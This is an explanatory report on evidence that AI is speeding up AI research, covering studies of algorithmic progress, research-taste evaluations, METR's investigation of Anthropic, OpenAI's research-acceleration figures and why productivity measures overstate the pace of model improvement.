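*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where past progress came from. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that together these gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other innovations, such as better data, contributed less than another tenfold gain.

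They then trained models of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The most important innovation was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extended to about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, these trends imply a total efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with size, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

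The 3,400-fold figure depends on extending the curves to training runs many orders of magnitude larger than those in the experiments. The study doesn't explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap between this figure and the earlier estimate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past algorithms also favoured large models because companies kept buying more computing power, so researchers looked for methods that would use it. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have found other methods that work well at small scale.

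Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers who run small tests could overlook innovations that help more in larger models. Small tests would have underestimated the transformer, but researchers would still have chosen it because it was already several times as efficient as earlier architectures in small models. They are more likely to overlook ideas that look useless or harmful until the model is large.

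Small improvements can also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the innovations in the experiments gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but together the innovations produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. If a company had thousands of AI researchers each finding a small gain, it couldn't simply multiply those gains to get the total.

Experiments on optimisers, the methods that adjust a model's parameters during training, have produced conflicting results on how well gains carry over to larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found that the advantage of the best over the standard method shrinks as models grow. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the advantage falls from roughly 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent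 Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found steady gains from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers adjusted the training settings correctly for each size, and a quickly shrinking advantage when they did not. Poor tuning can therefore make a good idea appear to fail at large scale, and tuning is the kind of routine work that AI could do.

One of these optimisers, Muon, came from the NanoGPT speedrun, where people train a model of only 124 million parameters. Developers later used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2. Cheap experiments can therefore produce ideas that are useful in frontier models, but confirming those ideas still requires a large, expensive run.

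### Choosing what to study

TasteVal supplies the problem, while *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) left more of the work to AI. It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked those researchers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Experts rejected both papers the agents wrote, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Two papers are a very small sample, and the agents used Opus 4.8, which scores well below Opus 5.5 on TasteVal.

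In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested an earlier step, judging which projects are worth doing. They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures whether AI shares the experts' preferences, not whether the experts were right.

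How much this weakness matters depends on how much progress comes from unusual ideas. Ord's doubts depend on the same question. In the results from Gundlach and colleagues, a single design change accounts for most of the gain. By contrast, METR (2026) classified the speedrun's 77 records and found that fairly simple improvements made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31-fold. All four records credited partly to AI were fairly simple improvements. But much of the speedup came from applying methods that people had already invented elsewhere, so the speedrun doesn't show that simple improvements would have been enough without those methods.

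These experiments therefore cover coding well and the choice of experiments fairly well, at least on small problems with a clear score. They have barely tested the choice of problems, and none of them tests whether AI can set a research direction that proves fruitful over several years. Such a test would take years, and the model being tested would be obsolete within months. Testing models on past decisions is a poor substitute, because their training data usually includes the outcomes.

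## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies use AI in their own research on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments, but outsiders rarely see the records. The best evidence comes from an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It suggests that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

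METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time investigators held about fifteen interviews with staff and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

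The data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use each one. Those dates are valuable because a model can speed up research inside a company without being released to the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

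Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and somebody can grade the result. The team said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. Progress was already fast in the comparison period, since the rate of progress on the public Epoch Capabilities Index had roughly doubled in early 2024.

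The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of that index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

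The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The later internal models' scores don't fit that pattern, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so it may partly have been catching up. The lower figure would then be closer to how much the whole field has sped up.

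Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. This matters because *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) had suggested that an unusually large amount of computing might explain Mythos Preview's jump, and that progress would slow again afterwards.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the total is twofold, AI's share alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as in the comparison period. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

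Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said confidential details could help competitors move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they made the work harder to check. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

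### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

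Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test code presumably left far more room for improvement than code Anthropic's engineers have worked on for years, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

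In a longer project that came closer to real research, teams of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, with 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

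Anthropic tested research judgement more directly with 129 moments in real work when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw everything up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 gave the better suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 64 percent. These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly. The improvement between the two models is more informative, though it also depends on Claude's judging.

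In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of its models. Anthropic concluded that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

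The private version was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a twofold speed-up as "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, concluding that Anthropic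 appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic's and METR's figures are both near two, but they measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what the same staff would achieve without AI. METR compared the progress of models with progress in 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, mostly measures how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, coding agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In November, OpenAI reported a median of $2,400, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used as much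 as $23,000. These figures measure OpenAI's use of AI, which can quadruple without quadrupling its research output.

The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also measures how often the agents succeed. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those for writing code to serve models to users. The average over all tasks therefore depends on which ones researchers choose to hand over.

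OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents can fail at about half of much shorter tasks and still meet this definition, because an intern can ask for help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

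The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so AI may not be the main reason. Researchers also asked their colleagues for technical help less often. One team stopped holding office hours for people with failing experiments and spent the time improving its systems.

### Why productivity overstates progress

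Different measures of Anthropic's speed-up give very different figures:

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Staff's average estimate of their own speed, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Research staff's median estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Progress on Anthropic's capabilities index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
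| The same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The largest figures describe how much people do or feel they do, and the smallest describe how fast the models improve.

Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same task. People also produce code they wouldn't have bothered with before, because code now takes so little effort to write. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had long put the work off and would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than that much of an engineer's time.

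Counts of completed tasks have the same weakness, because a task that takes a person four hours may contribute nothing to the next model. Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the AI. The rate will rise if researchers learn which tasks the AI is good at, even if the AI stays the same, and it will understate the AI's progress if they assign harder tasks as the AI improves.

Staff surveys depend on how well people can imagine working without AI. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

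The fourfold estimate comes from a later poll of 130 people, which solves the problem of sample size but not the others. In METR's randomised trial of 2025, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The twelvefold figure is weaker still, because it comes from informal polls on the company's Slack in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more valuable it made their work, because someone who finishes low-value tasks ten times as fast isn't ten times as useful.

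Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up one kind of work is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the whole job. Suppose a project takes ten hours, five of coding and five of everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes half an hour and the project takes 5.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the researcher would still work only twice as fast. To work four times as fast, the researcher would have to cut three-quarters of the total time, including much of the time spent on reading, thinking, meetings and waiting.

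This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. Kwa (2026) instead assumed that people produce more code when coding takes less time. If researchers still spend half their time coding, they get eight times as much code, which partly makes up for the work that goes no faster. In a standard economic model, their output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.83-fold. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful given Anthropic's caveat. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

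Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* covers the remaining step, from faster staff to faster progress. It points out that "four times more productive" could mean at least three things:

- The staff get as much done as they would if they did everything four times as fast, without AI.
- The company gets as much done as it would with four times as many staff, without AI.
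- The work that people did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first would be by far the most impressive, because extra staff would also have to coordinate their work. The last is much easier to achieve, because people who have AI choose work that suits it.

Redwood Research then estimates what the first kind of speed-up would do to AI progress. If staff work X times as fast with the same chips for experiments, research progress speeds up by about X<sup>0.55</sup>, because researchers spend more of their time waiting for experiments. Making staff four times as fast therefore makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress becomes:

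2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast

To double the rate of progress, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. With those values, staff working four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

Redwood Research doubted that Mythos Preview had made staff close to four times as fast. It guessed 1.55 times, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it saw. Redwood Research thought this estimate was far too high, and under its formula a fortyfold gain would make progress more than five times as fast.

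Applied in reverse to METR's later finding, the same formula implies that if AI makes progress 1.8 times as fast, staff are working about four times as fast. That is much more than Redwood Research's guess in the spring and much less than the staff's own estimate in October. AI improved a great deal in between, so the guess may have been right at the time. Index scores may also have risen faster than the abilities that matter for research, or the formula may be wrong.

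### Who benefits from the numbers

Anthropic has a strong financial interest in appearing to make fast progress, because investors pay more for a company whose product is improving quickly. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited the June figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company planned to hold the sale later in November and that it could be the largest ever.

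But Anthropic also has a reason to report a lower figure, because a twofold speed-up crosses a threshold in its safety policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the industry in September to slow down, a request that looks more urgent if AI is already speeding up AI research. These interests could bias the estimate in different directions, so a reader can't correct for them by simply lowering it.

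OpenAI announced a year in advance that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and then used its own measurements to decide that it had succeeded. METR is more independent because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see internal data.

### What a twofold speed-up means for the growth claim

If the pace of progress doubles and then stays constant, ten years of progress take five. That is a large change, but not an intelligence explosion. It could still bring forward the large increases described in the growth claim. At the usual rate, effective compute grows about a thousandfold in three years. If the speed-up on Anthropic's index reflects an equal speed-up in effective compute, that growth would take a year and a half.

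A single estimate of the current pace can't show whether progress will keep speeding itself up, as an intelligence explosion requires. Researchers would need comparable estimates over several generations of models. The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 don't meet that need, because the increase came from adding more models to the data. METR's investigation also doesn't test whether software could improve explosively on a fixed supply of chips, since Anthropic was adding both chips and staff.

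A speed-up of about two might also appear shortly before progress hits a bottleneck. In the ten-hour project, the speed-up approaches two as coding time falls toward zero, and rises no further until AI takes over some of the other work. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that finding is.

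Anthropic argues that progress could keep compounding even if AI never learns to choose good research problems. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. People could then spend nearly all their time setting directions. If setting directions is 5 percent of the work and AI does the other 95 percent instantly, research becomes 20 times as fast, or less if experiments have to wait for chips. The speed-up could not exceed 20 times unless AI also learned to set directions.

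METR's finding still surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Benjamin Todd projected from the trend in Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. The projects that people still lead are probably the hardest for AI, so AI's share could rise much more slowly as it approaches 100 percent.
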